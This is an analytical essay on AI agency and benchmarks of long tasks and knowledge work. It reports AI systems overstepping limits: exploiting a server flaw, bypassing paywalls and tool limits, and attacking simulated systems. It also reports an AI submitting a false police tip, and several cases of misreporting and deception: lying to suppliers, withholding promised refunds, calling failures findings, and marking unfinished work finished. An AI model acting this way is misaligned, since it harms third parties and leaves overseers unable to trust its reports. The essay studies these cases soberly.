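In a much smaller case, also from July, a model came closer to showing initiative. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, so it chose its own work within a very broad instruction. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a police tip form, which Claude filled in and submitted. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reported that the false tip began "I may have information regarding this case". Claude then claimed to remember someone nearby who matched the description, although the site gave no description.

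The police website marked Claude's false homicide tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Anthropic did not discover the tip until late September, and the police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions did not rule out submitting forms. Few employees would need a rule against inventing evidence in a murder case. Anthropic interprets the tip as example content that the model produced without trying to mislead anyone. If so, Claude showed poor judgement by treating a real police form as an exercise.

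Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) discloses the form submission along with three other kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get round limits on one of its tools. Some cases involved the websites of US government agencies. Anthropic said the real-world impact was minimal.

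According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic describes most of this behaviour as "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task because of a restriction, it works around the restriction instead of stopping. Persistence is normally a strength in an employee, but the models failed to distinguish deliberate obstacles from accidental ones. For example, a model should try to get around a broken link that prevents a download, but not a demand for payment.

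Greater intelligence did not remove the fault, since Bot Mutiny attributes several of the other cases to Anthropic's Mythos models, which are far more capable than Haiku. It's harder to say whether greater intelligence reduced the fault, because Anthropic did not say how many incidents occurred, how many transcripts it reviewed or what share of runs was affected (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*). The rate matters because a few lapses in a million runs might compare well with the record of human staff, but a few in a hundred would make the models too unreliable to employ.

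An experiment gives more direct evidence that training can change an agent's conduct separately from its intelligence. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes training a model from the company's large Opus class on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated, or could have, by earning a high score without doing the assigned task. Anthropic then placed the model in simulations based partly on that summer's incidents. The model tried hard to achieve high scores and was willing to do harm in the process, for example by attacking simulated systems outside its test environment. In the cybersecurity simulations, it behaved worse than the same model before this training and worse than several publicly available models.

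The two versions of the Opus-class model shared most of their training, so a difference in general intelligence probably does not explain why they behaved differently. To establish independence fully, researchers would also have to check that general ability stayed the same, and test whether improving a model's judgement makes it worse at anything. Anthropic found that other training environments, designed to teach good conduct, can substantially reduce cheating.

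Developers don't have complete control over the result, though. A company can intend to build a careful assistant and end up training a persistent and reckless one. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10% for faults, including opportunities to cheat and tasks that did not work. Human reviewers also dismissed some correct warnings, which left flawed environments in use. Anthropic suspects that such flaws contributed to the incidents it reported in July, in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

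### Intelligence and diligence in people

In humans, the personality trait closest to persistence is conscientiousness, the tendency to be organised, reliable and hard-working. *Who Does Well in Life?* reports a correlation of 0.27 between conscientiousness and cognitive ability in one sample of adults, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. If both traits follow a normal distribution, about 59 of every 100 people with above-average ability would also be above average in conscientiousness, compared with 50 if the traits were unrelated.

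Even this modest link may partly reflect openness to experience, a trait that covers curiosity and interest in ideas. In the same sample, openness correlated at 0.67 with conscientiousness and at 0.27 with cognitive ability. Holding openness constant reduces the correlation between conscientiousness and ability to about 0.12.

Other studies disagree about whether the relationship is positive. *The relations between personality, components of executive functions, and intelligence* suggests this is partly because questionnaires combine different habits under one name. It cites work by Di Blas and Carraro in which more intelligent people scored higher on perseverance but lower on orderliness. According to *How Cognitive Ability Shapes Personality Differentiation in Real Job Candidates*, a meta-analysis likewise found only a subtle connection between intelligence and conscientiousness. More able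 people had a slightly higher sense of their own competence and less liking for structured routines.

Openness has a more consistent link with intelligence. *Is There a "Gifted Personality"?* reports that meta-analyses put the correlation between 0.25 and 0.33. Neuroticism, the tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions, correlates with intelligence at between −0.10 and −0.15. A person's intelligence therefore slightly predicts how curious they are, and predicts even less well how hard they will work. This fits the idea that the components of agency can vary separately, but it is weak evidence about AI.

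One reason is that everyone in these samples is already an agent, with needs, habits and years of practice at running their own life. The studies measure small differences among these people, and a correlation among them can't show what happens in a system that does nothing until someone prompts it.

Genes, health and schooling may affect both a person's intelligence and their diligence, whereas a model's abilities depend on what its developers trained it to do. If companies give their largest models the most training on long tasks, intelligence and persistence will correlate strongly across models, but the correlation could disappear within a year if companies change that policy. Human questionnaires also record how people usually behave, often by their own account, but human-level agency is about what a system can do. The same model, with the same parameters, may also ask for approval constantly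 under one set of instructions and never under another, while people can't change their temperament so easily.

### Competition and predictability

A sceptic can accept that non-agentic AI is possible and still doubt that companies will limit themselves to it. Gwern argues that customers want results and that human approval slows work down, which implies that firms using agents would outcompete firms using tools. Bengio and colleagues describe an industry already moving towards agents. Drexler's bounded services also would not satisfy every customer. They can write an advertisement or price a product, but someone who wants an AI to make money for them without supervision is asking for an agent.

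Restraint might require an agreement among companies or a law. Anthropic has said the world would benefit from a lawful, verifiable way for the industry to coordinate its pace, which suggests it doubts how much one company can achieve by holding back alone. Human cloning is a somewhat encouraging precedent because it shows that societies can decline to use a technology. But many businesses already profit from AI agents, which makes restraint harder than it was with cloning, where few stood to profit.

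The reply to the sceptic is that firms also pay for predictability. Suppose a bold payroll system finishes 95% of its jobs alone and makes a serious mistake in 1%. A cautious one finishes 85%, passes the rest to a person and makes a serious mistake in 0.1%. Each finished job is worth £100 to the firm, and each serious mistake costs £20,000. On average, the bold system loses the firm £105 per job (£95 − £200), while the cautious one earns it £65 (£85 − £20). The cautious system is the better purchase if a serious mistake costs more than about £1,100. A firm producing rough drafts of advertisements, where mistakes cost almost nothing, would do better to buy a bold system.

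Developers have accepted some delays for the same reason. After finding the unintended actions, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. Earlier in 2026, it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and paused most new product features, mainly because its defences were not keeping up with its exposure to attack. Both measures were meant to be temporary, so they show that a company will slow down to make its agents safer to use, but not that it would give up agents.

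Predictability is also compatible with agency. The cautious payroll system earns more because it hands jobs back when it should, which takes judgement. Its owner may not want it to look for extra work, since every unrequested change risks a costly mistake. Customers who pay for predictability are therefore likely to get better judgement and less initiative. Competition would still push companies towards agents, but initiative might develop first in work where mistakes do little damage, and reach payroll departments only after the systems had built a good record elsewhere.

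## Does success at long tasks show agency?

AI systems now finish far longer tasks than they did in early 2025, but the three views explain this differently. If Soares is right, a system that reliably succeeds at long tasks must be pursuing goals. Someone who expects agency to lag can reply that the system has only become very good at completing the tasks it is given. Most of the evidence comes from METR's time horizon, the measure that settled Wyeth's bet, so how to interpret it depends largely on what a model has to do to score well.

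### How METR measures a time horizon

The method comes from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It has five steps:

1. Researchers collect tasks with a clear result. The original 170 came mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the easiest was to pick which of four files probably contains a password, which takes seconds. Speeding up a program that tests share trades took about eight hours.
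2. Skilled people do the tasks against the clock, with the same instructions and tools as the AI and a bonus for finishing quickly. The task's "human time" is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours.
3. Each model, in a simple scaffold, attempts each task about eight times. A program scores the attempts, and each counts as a success or a failure.
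4. The researchers fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of human time.
5. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the task's human time, $h$ is the model's 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, $h$ was 59 minutes and $\beta$ was close to 1. The curve therefore gives it an 80% chance at a 15-minute task, 50% at 59 minutes and 20% at four hours.

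METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how hard a task is, though people often take it to be the length of time a model can work alone. It also explains that agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. A model with a horizon of 27 hours has not necessarily worked on anything for 27 hours.

### The trend and how far to trust it

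Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every 212 days since 2019. Growth then sped up. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 as of August, compared with 185 for 2024. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from earlier that year, had already calculated the same rate but predicted that it would fall in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing power.

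In January, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 because the old tasks had become almost too easy to measure what models could do. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. By May it was warning that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable.

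METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 hours in February 2026 to 11 hours 59 minutes in March, after METR corrected a statistical mistake. When METR (2026) tested its other assumptions, leaving out publicly available tasks reduced the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes, just under the eight hours people mentioned when discussing Wyeth's bet. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspected that a few optimisation problems that happened to suit the model caused the difference. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

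The growth rate of time horizons is more robust than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28–47%. In the original study, only 286 of 558 human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded.

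However, equal multiples of human time don't always represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and estimated how difficult each task was for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbed steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

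### How small errors add up

The simplest explanation for why longer tasks are harder is that there are more chances to go wrong, as in Aguirre's 20-step job. If a model gets each step right with probability $r$ and can't recover from a mistake, it completes $n$ steps with probability $r^n$. It completes 100 steps 37% of the time if it gets each step right 99% of the time, and 90% of the time if that rises to 99.9%. Its chance of success falls to one half after about 69 steps in the first case and 693 in the second, so making a tenth as many errors lengthens the horizon about tenfold. In principle, a model could go from a one-hour horizon to a 27-hour horizon just by making errors one twenty-seventh as often.

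Recovering from errors helps a model complete long tasks, just as avoiding them does. Suppose a model makes an error on 5% of steps. If it notices and fixes four out of five errors, 1% of steps still contain an uncorrected error, and it completes 100-step tasks 37% of the time. If it fixes 49 out of 50, it completes them 90% of the time. Recovery is part of persistence, so on this account a longer horizon can reflect a gain in one component of agency.

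Records of how models fail support the view that success at long tasks shows agency. Kwa and colleagues sorted 31 failed attempts by GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model, by cause. GPT-4 failed 12 times because it kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1 failed that way only twice. But o1 gave up too early or submitted unchecked work 16 times, compared with eight for GPT-4. That may be because o1 was failing at harder tasks.

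The philosopher Toby Ord turned the idea of accumulating errors into a simple model in 2025. It assumes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human time, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The chance of completing a task of length $t$ is then

$$p = 2^{-t/h}$$

so the agent succeeds half the time at its 50% horizon $h$, a quarter of the time at $2h$ and an eighth at $3h$. Setting $p$ to 0.8 gives $t = h\log_2(1/0.8) \approx 0.32h$. An agent's 80% horizon should therefore be about 32% of its 50% horizon, whatever its level of ability.

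METR's results make it possible to check this. The figures below come from Kwa and colleagues for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tdko for GPT-5, and METR's March analysis for Opus 4.6.

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon in Ord's model | Estimated 80% horizon | Estimated 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min | 18% |
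| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 3 h 51 min | about 1 h 10 min | 10% |

All three shares are below 32%, and the newest model's is the lowest. Part of the discrepancy comes from using a logistic curve. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the curve can fit those failures only by sloping more gently, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. When METR counted Opus 4.6 as passing every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell to nine hours and its 80% horizon rose to more than two hours. Four other estimates, which used different curves and corrected for errors in the human times, put the share at 17–20%, which is closer to Ord's prediction but still well below it.

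If an agent's 80% horizon is less than 32% of its 50% horizon, its success rate falls faster than Ord's model predicts on short tasks and more slowly on long ones. One possible reason is that an agent that has worked for an hour without failing is less likely to fail in the next, perhaps because it has understood the problem by then. Another is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. Some short tasks are too hard for it, which lowers its 80% horizon, and some long ones are easy, which raises its 50% horizon.

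METR's data suggest that differences between tasks are at least part of the explanation. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks around its horizon, which take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed at about another third. If random slips were the whole explanation, it would have had a middling success rate on nearly all of them. Redwood Research's forecast for easily checked software tasks implies even bigger differences between tasks. It pairs a 50% horizon of one working year with a 90% horizon of hours or days, whereas Ord's model would give a 90% horizon of nearly two months.

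A longer horizon doesn't necessarily mean that a model is more persistent. The horizon grows if the model stays on track for longer, but also if it learns to do kinds of task that it used to fail every time. The second improvement could come entirely from knowledge, such as how to program a graphics chip.

### What the tasks leave out

Persistence is still the component of agency that these tasks test best. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. Like the payroll clerk's investigation, its typical long task resembles debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

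The early part of the trend provides little evidence even of persistence. Kwa and colleagues note that tasks of less than a minute test knowledge and do not require agency, and models from before 2023 failed all longer tasks. Most of the evidence on persistence therefore comes from the past few years. It doesn't yet cover the period of months in the working definition, since 27 hours is about a sixth of a working month.

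The tasks hardly test initiative, because each one begins with instructions. They come closest when an agent must look for information that the instructions don't provide, and Kwa and colleagues observed that agents struggled with this. The tasks test goal stability only slightly more, because an agent has one goal per attempt and no employer changes its priorities halfway through.

An agent needs judgement at the end of an attempt, when it has to decide whether its work is good enough to submit. But the instructions are complete, so it gains nothing by knowing when to consult someone. METR also checks attempts for cheating and corrects their scores. This keeps cheating from lengthening a model's horizon, but an honest model and one that often cheats could still have the same horizon. An employer would care a great deal about the difference, especially after the incidents that Anthropic reported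 in 2026.

A system that can't finish two days of programming without help is unlikely to be able to run a software project for months, so a short horizon is good evidence against human-level agency in that kind of work. Models have largely overcome this obstacle in software, but a long horizon is much weaker evidence for human-level agency, since even Tern would have one.

### Easy-to-check work and messy work

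Researchers and businesspeople widely share screenshots of METR's chart. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the people who post them often imply that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR denies that an eight-hour horizon would mean AI could automate all jobs. Its tasks cover few fields, suit someone new to a project, and are much "cleaner" than most paid work, which involves other people and results that a program can't score.

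The range of fields matters because progress has been uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures: METR's horizon, an index of mathematics tests, a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results and checked how well each predicted the later ones. Progress sped up on every measure except WeirdML. The best explanation was that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, followed a separate, steeper trend. They improved about two to three times as fast as other models.

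The three measures on which progress sped up mostly test programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easy to apply because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. The WeirdML result suggests that being easy to check isn't enough for a speedup, since a program can score that test too. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on those conditions. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

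METR's recent findings fit this pattern. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than the earlier Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks", but thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research. The November report also included open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models are improving at such tasks, but they remain much weaker at them than at coding, where they usually match or beat the skilled people METR has tested. Designing a useful test requires some initiative, because the designer has to decide what is worth measuring. Rating arguments requires taste, which is a different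 skill from knowing when to stop or ask.

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure messiness by listing 16 features that make real work harder, such as a novel situation, a limited resource or the need to coordinate with others in real time, and giving each of the longer tasks a point for every feature it had. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Among tasks of similar length, the success rate fell by about 8 percentage points with each extra messiness point. If that rate held beyond the range they tested, the success rate for a research paper would be at least 45 percentage points lower than for a task of average messiness and the same length.

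But between January 2023 and May 2025, models' success rate on tasks of under an hour rose by 40 percentage points on both the messier half and the cleaner half. If messy work is harder by a constant amount, models will reach any given standard on it later than on clean work, but the delay won't keep growing. This finding covers only mild messiness and predates most of the recent acceleration.

Familiarity with a workplace also affects how long tasks take. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to solve real problems from METR's own software as the people who maintained it. AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. If the same ratios applied to a 27-hour task, someone who knew the software could do it in 1.5 to 5.5 hours. This supports Patel's point that employers value what people learn on the job, although METR compared only a small number of problems.

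Evidence from inside AI companies suggests an even bigger gap between tests and real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projected horizons with figures from Google and from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which measures how coding agents speed up the company's research. At 80% success, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's other comparisons imply the internal horizons were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam also argues that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly than the projections did between June and October, which would mean the gap is widening.

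Naam converts ECI scores into METR horizons, so the projections are not direct measurements. METR's own figure of 27 hours at 50% success allows a rough check. If that model's 80% horizon is a tenth to a quarter as long, like those in the table, it is about three to seven hours, which is still 13 to 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Some of the remaining gap may arise because researchers can give an agent an impossible task, an objection that Naam discusses, whereas METR originally confirmed that a person could complete every task in its set. Even so, the comparison gives good reason to doubt that a horizon measured on clean tasks applies to a researcher's daily work.

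Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models office tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, not even the two in the title, which had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI supplied the tasks, so a lack of initiative in finding work can't explain the result. The models fell short even though their predecessors could already complete software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day.

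## Can AI do knowledge work without initiative?

Most jobs combine assigned tasks, like the ones Epoch AI set, with finding tasks, ranking them and knowing when to ask questions. The balance between the two determines whether AI can reach the knowledge-work milestone without human-level agency.

The usual occupational statistics don't show whether AI can do knowledge work without initiative. Workers surveyed for O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, rate how much freedom they have to determine their own tasks, priorities and goals. But a payroll clerk with plenty of freedom may still spend 38 hours of a 40-hour week on routine processing. Testing AI systems separately on work that requires initiative and work that doesn't gives better evidence.

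### Assigned tasks

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, tests models on assigned tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task is a written request, usually with some files, for a deliverable such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet. Experts from the same occupation compare the model's deliverable with a professional's without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

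Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* reports that the leading model in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47%. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 had reached parity with the experts by February 2026, and in May Every's *After Automation* (2026) put the best models at about 85%. A firm couldn't necessarily hand over 85% of its work, because the score doesn't measure how bad the losing deliverables are, and a firm that can't tell in advance which ones will be bad has to check them all.

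The tasks are also short for a model. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ran newer models on GDPval tasks. GPT-6 Astra used 24 turns per task and Claude Fable 5.1 used 60. In each turn, the model acts and reads the result.

The person who writes a GDPval request has already decided what needs doing and in what form. Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much this helps by cutting the requests to less than half their length, leaving out details such as where in the files to look. GPT-5 did worse on the shortened requests, and an employee with a broad brief often gets even less detail than those provided.

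Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of GDP, because AI's effects are so uneven. Their benchmark covers fields such as chip design and cybersecurity, where they expect the best models to matter most. This is a sensible way to track frontier models, but GDPval's sample is closer to what is needed to estimate how much of all knowledge work AI can do.

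### Whole projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, tests AI models on whole freelance projects. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the 240 projects came from 358 freelancers on Upwork and cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, video, audio and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as what the freelancer delivered. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate.

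When the benchmark appeared in October 2025, the best agent managed 2.5%. By June 2026 the record was 4.17%, and Udari Madhushani Sehwag of Scale AI told Human Resources Director's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* (2026) not to expect a rapid jump. One came within weeks. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. (A figure of 16.1% for Fable 5, which Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, passed on, comes from an earlier stage when evaluators had scored only 218 of the projects.)

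Some of the improvement came from the set-up. The newer models had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5, compared with $30 for earlier agents. The Center for AI Safety also found that agents were too optimistic about their own work, so it added a critic, a second agent that inspects each deliverable as a demanding client would and sends it back until it approves the work or the budget runs out. The scaffold therefore supplied some of the judgement, and it counts as part of the system because the same critic reviewed every kind of project.

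The failures look more like poor craft than poor agency. In the original analysis by Scale Labs, 45.6% of failed projects had amateurish work, 35.7% were incomplete and 17.6% had faulty files, with some projects failing in more than one way. Weak persistence might explain an incomplete video, but not a badly modelled ring. In one of the newer projects, GPT-5.5 had to produce a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. Its 3D model was crude and untextured, and it used an image generator to fake the picture that should have come from the model, which a client would object to at least as much as the poor modelling.

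Project length doesn't explain the failures either. Success rates on the RLI did not fall as projects took people longer, and if anything rose slightly, so a time horizon is a poor way to describe what AI can do on this work. Models still can't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

Sources disagree about how much the RLI tests beyond assigned work. Windfall Trust contrasts its underspecified briefs with GDPval's detailed ones. But Scale AI chose freelance projects partly because they are self-contained, and Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that the tasks in both benchmarks are too well defined for high scores to imply that AI could automate a whole profession. Both descriptions are fair. One brief asks for a 60-second advertisement for a tree-care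 company and supplies only the voiceover, leaving almost every visual decision open. Yet the client has already identified the need for an advertisement, and the benchmark excludes any project that requires talking to the client, so a model gets no credit for asking good questions.

Epoch AI's own test comes closest to an employee's situation. Six models each got 11 tasks, about as much context as a new hire, and their own workspace and Google account, with one attempt and no human help (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that the top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on which Epoch AI would assess an employee. The work on every task would still have needed revision or been rejected outright. Models had become reliable enough to take over only a basic chart-making task, so Epoch AI had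 removed it from the test.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Epoch AI's office tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model receives | A detailed request and files | A client's brief and files | Instructions and a new hire's context |
| What counts as success | Experts rate the work at least as good as a professional's | A reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good | The work meets every item expected of an employee |
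| Best score | About 85% (May 2026) | 15.8% (July 2026) | 65% of items, with no task fully met (October 2026) |
| Who found the work | A person | A person | A person |

The scores differ widely even though a person found the work every time. They aren't directly comparable, because the benchmarks use different kinds of work and standards. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reported in July that agents completed about one in four real work tasks on a University of California, Berkeley benchmark, which falls between the other scores. But if models still fail most assigned projects in animation or architecture, a lack of initiative can't be the main thing keeping them out of those jobs today.

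### Why parity changed so little

Models reached parity on GDPval while their economic effects remained muted. In a February essay for Epoch AI, the researcher Anson Ho attributed this gap to the way people build benchmarks. Scoring has to be quick and repeatable, so benchmarks favour clean tasks with a definite end. Ho instead gave AI tools three tasks from his own job. Claude Code rebuilt an interactive economic model as a website that worked but had the wrong numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that Ho, after two rounds of feedback and about forty comments, would rather have rewritten from scratch. ChatGPT's browser agent copied an article into a newsletter and made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the newsletter to more than ten thousand subscribers.

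One explanation for the muted effects is that models lack agency. Every, a media and software company of almost 30 people that automates as much as it can, found that each of its agents needs someone to direct it to the right task and decide whether the result is good. In one week in May, its customer-service agent took part in 65% of 202 conversations and closed 81 of them alone. For more complex work, Every says people set up each task and judge the result. In a review of six fields, from software to healthcare, Rathnayake (2026) similarly found that agents carry out tasks competently but struggle to determine when to act, pause, change strategy or involve a person. However, Every is a single firm with a business interest in the subject, and it goes beyond its evidence in concluding that automation will always create more expert work.

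A second explanation is that the models lack context, which is Patel's argument about learning on the job. Ho thought Claude's article suffered partly because Claude had too little information about his preferences. In Epoch AI's October test, the models had about as much context as a new hire would and still fell short, which gives some reason to doubt that context is enough. But they had only one attempt, with no chance to learn from corrections as a new hire would after falling short in the first week.

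The third candidate is slow adoption. Big companies take years to change how they work, whatever the technology can do. But generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). That figure includes anyone who uses AI at all, though, and a company's employees can all use a chatbot without the company reorganising any of its departments.

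Hong and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, which is that work that is two-thirds right still needs a person to find and fix the other third. Economic effects would then stay small until a model meets the standard for a task, and jump when it does. This explains the most with the fewest assumptions, and it applies to assigned work as much as to any other kind.

It also overlaps with the agency explanation, because some of the missing third is judgement. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported the failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A careful researcher would have seen so many blanks and looked for a mistake in the set-up. Hong and colleagues found that models generally did better on clearly defined tasks than on ones involving judgement.

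### When nobody assigns the work

A few experiments give a model an aim and leave it to find the tasks. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs gave each model $500 and a simulated vending machine. The model had to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee of $2. A run could use more than 20 million tokens, the fragments of words that models process. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs. The only person who tried the task spent five hours on it and finished with $844.

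Claude's worst run ended at $476, less than it began with. Every model had runs that collapsed, often after the model misread a delivery date or forgot an order and then became fixated on the consequences. In one run, Claude tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. The collapses weren't clearly linked to when the context window filled up, so running out of memory probably didn't cause them. The good runs required modest initiative, such as reordering before stock ran out. Because other runs collapsed, a model's average result reveals little about whether it could be left unsupervised.

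Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs' harder successor to Vending-Bench, lasts a simulated year and includes suppliers who overcharge. Starting with $500, Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would bring in around $63,000. The typical failure had also changed, because Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at staying on target, but its judgement about how to get there was a new worry. Told to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, it promised refunds it never paid and lied to suppliers to get better prices.

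In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs also had Claude Sonnet 3.7 manage a real shop, a small self-service one in Anthropic's San Francisco office, for about a month in spring 2025. Claude searched for suppliers of unusual products and started taking special orders after an employee suggested it. But it ignored a $100 offer for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15, sold metal cubes below cost, and gave discounts to nearly anyone who asked. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800. The project had no human shopkeeper for comparison, though Anthropic wrote that it would not have hired Claude for the job.

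In the second phase, which Anthropic described that December, newer Claude models ran shops in three cities and largely stopped losing money. Much of the improvement came from better tools and from procedures that forced the model to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. A second AI agent, acting as chief executive, helped less, and approved requests for leniency towards customers about eight times as often as it refused them. When the Wall Street Journal tried a similar machine in its newsroom, reporters talked it into giving away a PlayStation, and it lost more than $1,000. Simulated shops mostly don't include this kind of pressure from customers.

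The AI Village, run by the nonprofit Sage, is even more open-ended. Since April 2025 it has given a group of agents from several companies their own computers, a shared chat and a series of broad goals. The first was to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as possible, and four agents raised about $2,000 in a month. Later a group planned an event in a San Francisco park, and 23 people came. These totals are hard to interpret because neither project had a human team for comparison and both got some help from people watching. The agents also failed in clearer, everyday ways, losing time on web pages they couldn't operate and reporting unfinished work as finished.

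In December 2025 the agents' goal was to perform random acts of kindness. They decided to send unsolicited thank-you emails to well-known programmers, and one of them, Rob Pike, responded furiously in public. Nobody had told the agents to email anyone, so this was a kind of initiative, but they evidently lacked the basic understanding of people needed to see that an automated thank-you from a company's AI might be unwelcome.

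These results come from models several generations behind those on sale in December 2026, so they are a poor guide to how often current systems fail. The real café and shop that 80,000 Hours described in 2026 suggest that the trials have at least become more ambitious. The older experiments do show that an agent with a broad aim will find plenty to do but has more trouble telling which of those things are worth doing.

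### Help that nobody asked for

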